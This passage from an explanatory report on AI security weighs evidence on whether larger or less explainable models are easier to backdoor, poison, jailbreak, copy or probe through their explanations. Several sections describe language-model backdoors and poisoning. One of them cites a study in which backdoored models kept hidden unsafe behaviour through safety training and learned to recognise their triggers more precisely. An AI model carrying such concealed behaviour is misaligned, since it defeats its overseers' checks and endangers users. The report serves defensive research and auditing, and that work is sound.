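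The main measure of success was AUC, this time for ranking trojaned models above clean ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The weight-analysis scores below come from one team, and the trigger-inversion scores are the best that Reese and colleagues list. The average file size, calculated from each dataset's totals, roughly indicates model size.

| Type of model | Average file size | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
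|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained by trial and error, simpler task | 0.3 MB | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Malware detectors | 8 MB | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic monitors | 61 MB | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Agents trained by trial and error, varied task | 69 MB | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Object detectors | 295 MB | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question-answering models | 572 MB | 0.95 | not listed |

Trigger inversion did much better on object detectors, which locate things in images. Neither approach did well on network traffic. A method that worked in one domain often failed in another, and the teams had to work hard to adapt it.

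### Does a larger model hide a trojan better?

Reese and colleagues explain why weight analysis should get harder as networks grow. A small network with a difficult task needs nearly all its capacity, so a backdoor has to disturb weights the task depends on, and the changes tend to stand out. A large network with an easy task has many parameters it hardly needs, so a backdoor can consist of many slight changes that together have a strong effect. If an effect requires changing 100 weights by an average of 0.01, spreading it over 10,000 weights requires an average change of only 0.0001, which is easily lost among the normal differences between weights.

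One of the teams tested this by comparing models of different sizes with the same dataset and trigger type. Detection accuracy fell as model size increased, which is direct evidence that size can help hide tampering from this method.

The size of the effect is uncertain, however. Some of the decline may come from a shortage of examples, because a larger model provides more summary figures and the classifier needs more example models to learn which figures matter. The design of a network also matters, and backdoors may be easier to see in some families of image classifier than in others. The question-answering models in the table were the largest, yet weight analysis scored 0.95 on them.

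Detection also depends on how the trojan got into the model. Early in the programme, the test team trained its image classifiers from random starting points, so even two clean classifiers had very different weights. Later, it often added trojans to existing models, which changed their weights only slightly. Reese and colleagues say that this made detection easier in some ways, especially for weight analysis. But a buyer needs a trusted copy of the original model to see what changed, and someone who receives an unfamiliar model doesn't have one.

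Trusted examples are also hard to produce for large models. One round on sentiment classification supplied 1,656 models for training the detectors, while the first round on large language models supplied 12.

### Alarms about innocent models

Detectors can also fail by raising false alarms. Reese and colleagues report that these were a major problem throughout TrojAI, often because a detector mistook a poorly trained model for a trojaned one. A model that regularly confuses two road signs may have a trojan, or it may be bad at telling them apart. The test team tried to reduce this confusion by making its models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could. Many models outside the programme are made less carefully, so the detectors would probably raise more false alarms on them.

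About half of TrojAI's models had trojans, whereas presumably very few real models do. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 models in a repository have backdoors, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the clean models. It would raise 90 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. A detector like this could help decide which models to investigate further, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a supplier.

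Some alarms are hard to classify as either true or false. The programme found that models can develop weaknesses that nobody planted but that an attacker could exploit in much the same way as planted trojans. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. They often come from shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. The horse classifier that relied on a source tag had this kind of weakness.

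Researchers studying object detectors found that patterns that fool a model naturally can closely resemble planted triggers. Some patterns fooled untampered models more than half the time. When the researchers searched for planted triggers, they often recovered only an approximate version, which worked 50–70% of the time. They could not distinguish natural patterns from planted ones by success rate alone, so they also compared how confident the model was in each case.

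A detector may therefore find a real weakness without showing that anyone intended it. Identifying who was responsible requires other evidence, such as records of where the data came from and who had access to the weights. The cause matters less to an owner who only wants a safe model, and Reese and colleagues say some of TrojAI's methods can also help find and fix accidental flaws.

### Removing a trojan

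An owner who finds a trojan could discard the model, but training a replacement may be very expensive. TrojAI therefore held rounds on repairing models and scored the results with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 90% to 45% and the model's accuracy from 80% to 76%, its fidelity is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. A repair scores low if it leaves the trojan in place or ruins the model's accuracy.

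The best repairs to image classifiers worked well. A method from SRI International, which corrects a model's activations while it runs, achieved a fidelity of at least 0.94. Deleting suspicious weights achieved only 0.52. It also left clean models only 51% accurate, so using it as a precaution could badly damage a clean model. Repairs to language models were less successful. The highest fidelity in a snapshot of Reese and colleagues' leaderboard was 0.52.

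Even a high score does not prove that a model is clean. NIST could measure how much of an attack remained because it had planted the trojans and kept examples of the triggers. An owner who doesn't know the trigger has no such examples, so testing the repaired model is as hard as it was before the repair. The model might also contain another trojan that the repair did not affect. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved and that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

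Further safety training does not reliably remove backdoors either. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, in which backdoors in language models survived standard safety training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so the unsafe behaviour remained but was harder to find.

### The verdict on language models

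Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis". They argue that traditional detection methods are obsolete and require too much computation, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

This seems to conflict with the perfect AUC of 1.00 that two teams achieved in the programme's first round on language models. The hidden test set contained only 12 models. If half had trojans, random guessing would rank them perfectly about once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But success on 12 similar models does not establish that a detector would work on the wide variety of language models in use.

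One of the winning methods, from a team led by Purdue University, searches for the text that a backdoor makes a model produce, rather than for the trigger. A model that has learned to give a fixed response tends to continue it with unusual confidence once it has the opening words. The detector tries many possible openings and checks for this confidence. On a broader set of 125 language models, it had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods the researchers had adapted.

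That is strong evidence that defenders can find backdoors with fixed responses. The method would probably miss a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code differently each time, because there would be no fixed text to recover. Language models also made up only 194 of TrojAI's 19,264 models, or about 1%. The verdict is therefore partly a judgement about attacks that TrojAI did not test thoroughly, but the programme's successes do not refute it.

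### What theory allows

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain backdoors, even with full access to the model.

A more recent result favours defenders when an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels on poisoned training examples (Kaneko, 2026, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*). The model has only those examples from which to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with full access to the model and as many representative examples as the attacker used can therefore learn the same rule by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot plant the backdoor this way.

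Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For a rule that was easy to learn, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85–93% accurate. For a rule that was hard to learn, neither the models nor the reconstructions did better than chance.

The proof does not apply to backdoors introduced by other routes, so it does not contradict the earlier result. It also concerns working out a backdoor's rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender must first have examples of the trigger, perhaps from an attack already noticed. Kaneko found that an existing trigger-inversion method could supply good enough examples for simple and moderately complicated triggers, but for the most complicated ones tested, the reconstruction was usually not accurate enough.

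## Are larger and less explainable models easier to attack?

Security agencies have suggested that unnecessary size helps attackers fool a network, poison it or extract its training data. These risks are separate from that of hidden backdoors, because a large network may hide a backdoor well and still be no more vulnerable to these more direct attacks than a small one.

Section 2.4 of *Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the most specific warning. A model with too much capacity for its dataset may perform well, but the NCSC thinks it may also be easier to exploit. Such a model is more likely to memorise training data, and it gives attackers extra room to hide malware. It may also behave unreliably on a larger share of possible inputs if the training data do not cover them adequately. The NCSC therefore asks developers to justify a model's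 complexity, start with highly interpretable methods where possible, and consider removing unnecessary neurons or weights. The first version of this guidance, *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), already asked for capacity in proportion to requirements.

NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in 2023, with the backing of agencies from 18 countries. The guidelines say "there may be benefits to using simpler, more transparent models" for debugging, audit and regulatory compliance. They also say that the number of parameters affects how well a model copes with changes in its inputs, but not whether more parameters help or hurt.

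More recent guidance has not settled this question. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, a newer NCSC paper lists large model sizes among the reasons that machine-learning systems have a larger attack surface than traditional software, but this does not compare large models with small ones. In December 2025 the European standards body ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, a standard that WiredGov reports builds on the 2023 guidelines and a UK code of practice.

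### New ways in, or old ones that nobody notices

Replacing the lender's points score with the network adds no entry points to the attack surface as NIST defines it. Opacity could still create weaknesses that a readable model would not have, or it could leave the weaknesses unchanged but make the owner slower to notice them.

Suppose the lender set the network's weights so that it made the same decision as the points score for every applicant. The model would grow from six numbers to 10,801, and nobody could read it, but exactly the same false answers would fool both. Opacity alone therefore creates no new adversarial examples. It would, however, hide the uncapped deduction for long employment, which a dishonest applicant could exploit by claiming thirty years in one job.

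The NCSC generally argues for understanding models mostly because it helps people detect problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* quotes the agency's view that software security relies on understanding how a component or system works. Tech Monitor quotes an NCSC blog post that calls it "often challenging (or even impossible) to fully understand" a model's behaviour, and reports that people miss some vulnerabilities as a result. The TrojAI finding that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew also concerns detection.

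In practice, training rarely gives a larger model the same function as a smaller one. The larger model's function could be easier or harder to attack, so the effects of size need separate evidence.

### Memorised training data

A model that has memorised a record may reveal it. If each of the lender's five inputs can take 20 values, one applicant's record contains about 21.6 bits of information. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the network could store about 1,800 records, while the points score could store one. These estimates are rough, because the 3.6-bit figure comes from transformers and varies even among them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the experiment with random labels on another family of transformers. Storage again rose roughly in proportion to model size, but at only about 0.8 bits per parameter, which would reduce the network's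 capacity to about 400 records. Li cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge.

A model with room to memorise its training data will not necessarily do so. On real text, Morris and colleagues found that models retained more about individual training examples as parameters increased, and less as the dataset grew. They also tested how well an attacker could tell 64-token training examples from other text, with a score where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect.

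| Parameters | Training examples | Tokens per parameter | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 7 | 0.53 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 7 | 0.55 |

The larger model has over 12 times as many parameters but was about equally exposed when its training data grew in proportion. This supports the NCSC's wording, which concerns capacity too high for the dataset, but not a general warning about large models. Today's language models are typically trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, and Morris and colleagues predict that this kind of attack on them would do no better than guessing on the average example. They mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on around 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or 0.05% of that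 text.

Earlier researchers usually measured memorisation by extraction. In 2019, for example, Carlini and colleagues counted a string as memorised if a model could produce the second half when given the first. Morris and colleagues object that a model may complete a string without having memorised it, just as it can answer a sum it has never seen. In their experiments with large datasets, models completed passages from the training data hardly more often than passages they had never seen.

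Those results are reassuring about average passages in deduplicated data. Repeated or unusual passages could still be at risk in a very large model. Readable models can leak data too. If a decision tree keeps splitting until every past applicant has a separate end point, anyone who reads the tree can see much of the training data.

### Poisoned training data

The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is stronger for poisoning. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misclassify text. The model with 3 billion parameters made the intended mistake more than twice as often as the one with 770 million. But in a second experiment, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was less susceptible than the other two. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) points out this mixed result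 and notes that the study covered only three sizes of one model.

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them harmful. One set encouraged models to comply with harmful requests, another encouraged political bias, and a third planted a backdoor that made models write insecure code. After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more of the first two behaviours. They also tended to learn more of the backdoor behaviour, but this trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

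One family, Gemma 2, probably showed the opposite trend, with larger versions less susceptible. The backdoor result also became significant when the researchers excluded Gemma 2, but there is no obvious reason to exclude it. Its results suggest that how developers train a model can outweigh the effect of size. Bowen and colleagues also consider that the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually vulnerable.

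Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training data, while Souly and colleagues gave larger models more. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size they tested, and that the number required did not fall as models grew. Size did not protect models from poisoning in either study.

Bowen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the trend they found. One is that larger models generally learn more from each example, which would include harmful ones. The other is that their safety training may be easier to undo. Neither reason depends on how explainable the models are.

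### Why robustness may require more parameters

The best argument against the NCSC's warning comes from a theorem about models' sensitivity to small changes in input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that, under certain conditions, a model needs far more parameters to fit its data smoothly than to fit them at all.

They measure sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio of the change in a model's output to the change in its input. When this number is small, no slight change to an input can move the output far. Suppose a model f fits noisy training data so closely that its error is below the noise level, meaning that it has matched some of the noise as well as the real pattern. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem states that

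Lip(f) ≥ √(nd/p)

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant, n is the number of training examples, d is the number of inputs in each example and p is the number of parameters.

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. The bound then depends on the size of the model:

| Parameters | nd/p | Minimum sensitivity, up to constants |
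|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 470 | 22 |
| 10 million | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| 47 million | 1 | 1 |

Merely fitting 60,000 examples takes about 60,000 parameters. Fitting them with a sensitivity of about 1 takes 784 times as many.

The proof begins with a single function, chosen before anyone sees the data. In many high-dimensional spaces, a function that changes slowly has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match labels that vary at random. If its Lipschitz constant is L, the chance that it matches all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For any of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the data, p must be at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

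The result suggests that extra capacity is not simply a security risk, because a model without it may have to be fragile. But the theorem gives only a minimum number of parameters. A network with 47 million could still be highly sensitive, since training might not find a smooth function. The NCSC could therefore be right that large models often behave unreliably where data are scarce, even if only a large model could behave well there.

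The bound also does not apply to models that do not fit the noise in their training data. Bubeck and Sellke note that a developer might avoid the bound by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. It normally does not apply to the lender's points score either, because six numbers cannot fit the noise in thousands of loan records.

Another condition is isoperimetry, a property of the data that makes slowly changing functions nearly constant. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) showed that without it the bound weakens to about √(n/p). For the 100,000-parameter network, this lowers the minimum from 22 to about 0.8, which barely restricts it. The original theorem uses a measure of error meant for models that predict quantities, but *The Price of Robustness* (2026) makes a similar argument for classifiers.

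Bubeck and Sellke compared their theorem with an earlier experiment on MNIST, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Both parameter counts are well below the 47 million the theorem would require if all 784 pixels varied independently, but images of digits vary in far fewer independent ways. If the effective number of dimensions is between 15 and 150, the theorem would require roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke describe this comparison as highly speculative.

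### Language models of different sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked language models from two families, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, mostly after adapting them to classify text. Larger models were sometimes much harder to attack. Among models that classified film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest but less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion parameters. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of words, size made no apparent difference.

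The benefits of size were more consistent after adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to become equally robust, although training them took more computation. They were also often more robust to attacks somewhat different from those they had trained on. At every size, the attacker gained an advantage when both attacker and defender doubled their computation. That advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think it could eventually disappear if the trend continues.

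Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly tested jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) compared ten models with 12 billion to 1 trillion parameters and found a rank correlation of only −0.12 between size and the attack's success (p = 0.74). The attack always succeeded against models with 12 billion and 675 billion parameters, and succeeded least often, 42% of the time, against the largest model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Ten models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction, but a smaller comparison also found no clear trend with size. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attacks succeeded 31% of the time against a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 62% against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 18% against an 8-billion-parameter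 Llama model.

The models in these comparisons differ both in size and in how companies trained them. Tests within one model family reduce the training differences, but their results still conflict. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Breaching the larger models took up to 2.8 times as much computation with one attack and 20 times with another, but the success rates were similar. Some of the extra computation may have little to do with better defences, because each query to a larger model takes more computation and the largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest.

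Larger models can be easier to attack than smaller ones. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that the smallest model in each family was the most robust when an attack interfered with the model's reasoning. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three sizes of a reward model, which scores other models' answers. One attack worked better as size increased, but the middle-sized model was generally the most robust.

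A model's ability to do the task may matter more than its parameter count. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 models that had to learn a task from examples in the prompt, some with deliberately wrong labels. Models that did the task poorly even with correct labels had almost no robustness. Among the others, greater capacity generally helped, but parameter count was only a rough measure of capacity. For example, a 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than one with 7 billion.

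### Simple models can be fooled too

The applicant who was refused under the points score was only one point over the limit, and could have got a loan by claiming four years in the present job instead of three. Linear models with many inputs are also vulnerable because small changes add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues described in 2014. If 10,000 inputs each have a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every input by 0.01 in the right direction moves the total by 1.

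Decision trees are vulnerable at their thresholds. If a tree's rule is to reject anyone with less than two years in a job, a difference of one day can reverse the decision. The output jumps there, so the tree's Lipschitz constant is infinite. Bubeck and Sellke use this constant to measure robustness, and by that measure even a tree with a single question is less robust than a smooth network.

The best attack on a simple model is also easier to find. Barceló and colleagues ask how few changes to an input would reverse a decision, and the answer is useful to attackers as well as to honest applicants. It can be found quickly for linear models and trees, but the problem is NP-complete for networks. This gives networks little protection, however, because an attacker can use any change that works, even if it isn't the smallest.

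Readability helps the lender respond. A reviewer who looks at the points score can see that applicants benefit from exaggerating their time in a job, and the lender can ask employers to confirm it. With the network, the lender might learn of the problem only after many of these applicants had failed to repay their loans.

### Size, capability, deployment and opacity

Larger models tend to be more capable, more widely used and harder to explain, so a correlation between size and successful attacks would not show which of these was responsible.

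Some attacks work only on more capable models. Bowen and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Danny Halawi and others in which a fine-tuning attack worked on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5, because the weaker model could not learn a skill the attack required. Greater capability can also help a model resist attacks. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* found that the same model resisted attacks substantially better when it reasoned at length before answering. Size could not explain the difference, because the model's parameters were unchanged.

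How a model is deployed can enlarge its attack surface, as NIST defines the term. A model that reads web pages and sends emails has more entry points than the same model in a simple chat window, and a successful attack can do more damage. NCSC and CISA therefore advise developers to restrict the actions that an AI component can trigger. Howe and colleagues add that more capable models are more attractive targets. If a company gives a larger model more access because it is more useful, the added risk comes from the access.

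The effect of opacity is the hardest of these to assess. Howe et al. and Bowen et al. varied model size, and the jailbreak studies compared models that differed in several ways at once. None of these studies changed how readable a model was while keeping its size, accuracy and use the same. In the earlier comparison of music models, an interpretable design lost less accuracy under attack, but the models differed in design as well as readability.

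Researchers could run a better test using Cammarata's two versions of InceptionV1, which differ in readability but not in size or training data. They could attack both networks to see whether the less readable one was easier to fool, then plant the same flaw in each and measure how long reviewers took to find it. This would not completely isolate the effect of opacity, because the design changes that made the neurons readable might also affect robustness.

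## Can explanations themselves help an attacker?

If the lender tells refused applicants how each answer affected their score, they learn what to improve, but dishonest applicants also learn which answers to lie about. Explanations reveal information about a model that its decisions alone do not, and attackers can use that information. Attackers can also tamper with the explanations.

Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, reviewed over 70 publications on such attacks, up to March 2024. The harms they describe fall into four groups:

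| Attacker's aim | Role of the explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the model | It shows which inputs matter most, so the attacker can change fewer of them | An image classifier errs after changes to a few important pixels |
| Copy the model | It adds information to each answer | A rival reproduces a lender's secret credit-scoring model |
| Learn about people | It differs for people in the training data, or reflects someone's private details | An outsider finds out that a hospital trained a model on a certain patient's record |
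| Mislead the reader | The attacker changes the explanation and leaves the prediction alone | The highlighted area of a scan moves, and a radiologist takes a biopsy from the wrong place |

Most published methods for falsifying explanations require detailed knowledge of the model, including its weights, so Pachl and colleagues expect mainly developers and malicious insiders to use them. Using explanations to fool a model can take much less knowledge, which makes it a more practical threat to a company that offers a public service.

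### Copying a model

Rudin argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity could replace the model. An attacker trying to steal the model wants such a replacement, so a more faithful explanation may reveal more of what they need to copy it.

Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that explanations can help an attacker. They studied services that return a gradient with each answer. A gradient lists how fast the output changes as each input changes. For the lender's points score, the gradient is always 3, 2, 1, −1, −1, so a single query would reveal everything except the cut-off.

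Networks take more queries. For a network with one layer of h neurons between its d inputs and its output, Milli and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, roughly h log h gradients are enough to recover the model. An attacker who sees only the model's decisions needs at least about d × h queries. With 784 inputs and 100 neurons, that is about 460 gradients or 78,400 decisions, ignoring constants. Fewer gradients are needed because each one contains a number for every input, while a decision is a single answer.

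In an experiment on handwritten digits, the researchers' copy of the model reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. Gradients also cut the number of queries about tenfold for two larger image classifiers, although the target accuracy was lower. The models' parameters stayed hidden throughout. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) therefore object to calling such a system a "black box" without specifying what it returns.

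Another common kind of explanation, the counterfactual, describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. The refused applicant might learn that a fourth year in the same job would have been enough. This is useful to the applicant, but it also shows where the line between approval and refusal lies. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues used counterfactuals from 1,000 queries to copy a model of people's incomes, and the copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time. More recently, Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees and random forests exactly, so some of the models that are easiest to read are also easy to copy in full.

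More explanation does not always mean more leakage. In one comparison that Oksuz and colleagues describe, gradients cut the queries needed to copy an image classifier to a given accuracy from 20 million to a still large 2.5 million. Smoothed gradients helped the attacker on some datasets but were less effective on another. In a different study, scores for individual pixels gave the attacker too little information to be useful.

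### Learning about people

In 2021, Reza Shokri and colleagues found that gradient-based explanations can reveal who was in the training data, because their scores tend to vary by different amounts for records the model was trained on and records it was not. According to Pachl and colleagues, the risk was significant for tables of data but not for images. Shokri and colleagues also conjectured that explanation methods that alter inputs and watch the output would be safe.

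Liu and colleagues later attacked an image classifier using seven explanation methods, including two of the kind that Shokri and colleagues had thought safe, and achieved AUCs of 0.915 to 0.931. When they wrongly flagged only 0.1% of records outside the training set, they correctly identified 2.2–3.7% of those in it. With 10,000 records in each group, that would mean 220 to 370 correct identifications and about 10 mistakes. But a version of the attack without explanations also did much better than older methods, so explanations account for only part of the success.

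The risk also varies between datasets. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested counterfactuals on HELOC, the credit data that FICO released for its 2018 competition. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their attack identified 5.13% of the people in the training data. In several tests on two other datasets, it did little better than guessing.

In *DeepLeak* (2026), which covers 15 explanation methods, Oksuz and colleagues report finding up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier attacks of this kind. Their countermeasures reduced leakage by 46.5–95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. An explanation's sensitivity and sparsity predicted leakage better than the type of method did. This suggests that developers can make explanations considerably safer without withdrawing them.

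Stronger protection may involve larger trade-offs. In Ezzeddine and colleagues' study of brain recordings, counterfactuals raised the accuracy of a membership attack from 58% to 77%. Differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to limit the influence of any one record, reduced the leakage but made the system less useful. *Explanations Leak* (2026) describes accuracy, explanation quality and resistance to privacy attacks as competing objectives.

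A readable model can be less private than a black box. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a study by Naretto and colleagues in which membership attacks succeeded more often on interpretable decision trees, and on simple models trained to imitate black boxes, than on the black boxes themselves. Overfitting is a likely reason. Some explanations also disclose records directly, by showing users the training examples that most influenced a decision.

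An explanation can also reveal private information about the person it describes, even if that person was never in the training data. Suppose the refused applicant posts their score breakdown online: 3 for missed payments, 4 for other loans, 1 for credit applications and −3 for years in the job. Anyone who knows the points system can tell that the applicant has missed one payment and has two other loans. Luo and colleagues showed that attackers could reconstruct people's private inputs from explanations of models on services run by Google, Microsoft and IBM. Limiting queries does not prevent this, because the attacker needs only a shared or stolen report.

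### Explanations that look innocent

Sometimes a model's owner wants to hide how it makes decisions. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race or gender. They showed that LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for scoring the influence of each input, could attribute the decisions to harmless inputs. A lender could use such a model to discriminate while giving a regulator a plausible explanation for every refusal.

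Pachl and colleagues suggest using digital signatures to show that nobody has altered an explanation. A signature would protect a regulator from an outsider who tampers with the lender's reports, but not from a dishonest lender, who could sign a false explanation. A better check is to compare the model's decisions for real applicants of different races, which requires access to the model or its records. Addressing this harm therefore requires more disclosure, even though the usual remedy for copying is to disclose less.

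### When a model shows its reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text can be valuable to a competitor even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. When OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one of its motives.

Studies of smaller models suggest why a rival would want the full text. Yan and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers to match the originals' predictions and explanations. Adding the explanations improved the copies' accuracy by up to 9.25 percentage points on a set of small colour photographs, but by only 1.25 points on handwritten digits, a much easier task. Those figures do not apply to language models, but written reasoning could help a rival similarly by giving its model worked steps to imitate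 as well as final answers.

OpenAI also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It therefore chose not to train the model to make its reasoning acceptable to users, and did not want to show them the unfiltered text. The company acknowledged that hiding the text had disadvantages. A user who sees only a summary may be unable to find the step where an answer went wrong. An outside auditor has a bigger problem, because the summary may leave out the passage that would have raised concern.

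### NIST's trade-off

NIST (2025) states more broadly, in its attack taxonomy report, that explainability and adversarial robustness trade off against each other, and that it "may not be possible" to maximise all the attributes of trustworthy AI at once. The report's lead author, Vassilev (2025), calls this "impossible" in his slides, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*.

The report cites two references for the trade-off between explainability and robustness, and neither appears to measure it. One is a 2020 paper by Jabbari and colleagues whose title refers to trade-offs between interpretability and fairness. The other combines the title of one article with the authors and journal details of another. The title comes from *You Can't Have AI Both Ways* (Bak, Madai and colleagues, 2022), which is about balancing privacy against access to health data. The authors and journal details come from *Explainable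 artificial intelligence* (Minh, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a general review whose abstract mentions a trade-off between explainability and performance and lists security as a separate challenge.

The claim may still be right in one sense. Milli and colleagues showed that explanations can help an attacker copy a model, and an attacker can use the copy to prepare adversarial examples. This risk depends on what the owner discloses, and it does not mean that a more understandable model is inherently easier to fool. Limited evidence from image classifiers and music models suggests that models can become both more understandable and harder to fool.

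Even if no model can maximise both explainability and robustness, a gain in one does not always reduce the other. NIST illustrates trade-offs with a Pareto front, the set of designs in which any improvement in one attribute makes another worse. A model that is not on the front can become both more explainable and more robust. Nobody has mapped the front for these two attributes, so a developer has little reason to assume that their model is already on it.

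### More detail for trusted people

NCSC advises organisations to consider what attackers could learn before publishing details of a system. For example, a company that names the open model it adapted lets attackers practise on that model first. For systems in use, NCSC recommends matching the level of detail to each person's role. Ordinary users would normally get only the output they need, while trusted maintainers and developers could see much more. People who need transparency but are not fully trusted might get a summary or a graph, less precise figures, or a limited number of queries.

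The lender could tell applicants that missed payments and other loans counted most against them, and show the exact points only to its own staff. This would slow down attempts to copy the model and reveal less about the people in the training data. It would work best while the model stays secret and attackers depend on what the service returns.

Attackers can sometimes work out explanations for themselves when a service withholds them. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks that kept part of their advantage against services that offered no explanations, and the NCSC acknowledges that some attacks need only the model's output. Once the weights leak, or the developer publishes them as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, anyone with enough computing power can calculate gradients for any input. Withholding explanations then deprives honest users of information that a capable attacker can still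 get.

Roles also don't separate honest applicants from dishonest ones. Both apply through the same form and have a claim to know why the lender refused them. Pachl and colleagues note that European data protection law encourages organisations to give people understandable reasons for such decisions. Checking applicants' answers, for example with their employers, would limit the fraud.

The most serious gap is that NCSC does not mention outside auditors, though it names maintainers and developers as examples of people who should get detailed access. Auditors could easily be treated as people who need transparency but are not fully trusted, and so receive only summaries. An auditor who sees only summaries could miss a model like the ones Slack and colleagues built. Role-based access can reconcile security with outside scrutiny only if independent auditors can test the model itself, under controls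 that stop them from passing on what they learn.

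## Can a network be built to be understandable without losing capability?

An auditor with full access to a model may learn little from it if nobody can read its parameters, so some developers have built deep networks with parts that people can read. One design makes the network reach its decisions through named concepts, and another removes most of the connections between neurons. Unlike a points score or a sum of curves, these networks can handle images or language. But so far the largest are only partly readable, and the ones people can trace in more detail are tiny and very expensive to train.

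### Deciding from named concepts

Suppose the lender also collects a year of bank statements from each applicant. A points score cannot use them directly, because a single transaction means little by itself. A concept bottleneck model would work in two stages. A deep network reads the statements and scores the applicant on concepts that people have chosen, such as "steady salary" or "behind on rent". A simpler model then makes the decision from those scores alone. If that model is a points score, a reviewer can read it in full.

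*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) introduced this design, which lets people correct a model as well as interpret it. If the network wrongly scores an applicant as behind on rent, a loan officer can change that score and see the new decision. In a test on knee X-rays, supplying the true values of two concepts cut the model's root-mean-square error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

The network that scores the concepts is still opaque, however. A reviewer can see that the lender refused someone for being behind on rent, but not which transactions led to the network's score for that concept. Someone also has to label the concepts in the training examples. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a newer version that avoids this labeling by using a language model to propose the concepts and another model to score how well each image matches them.

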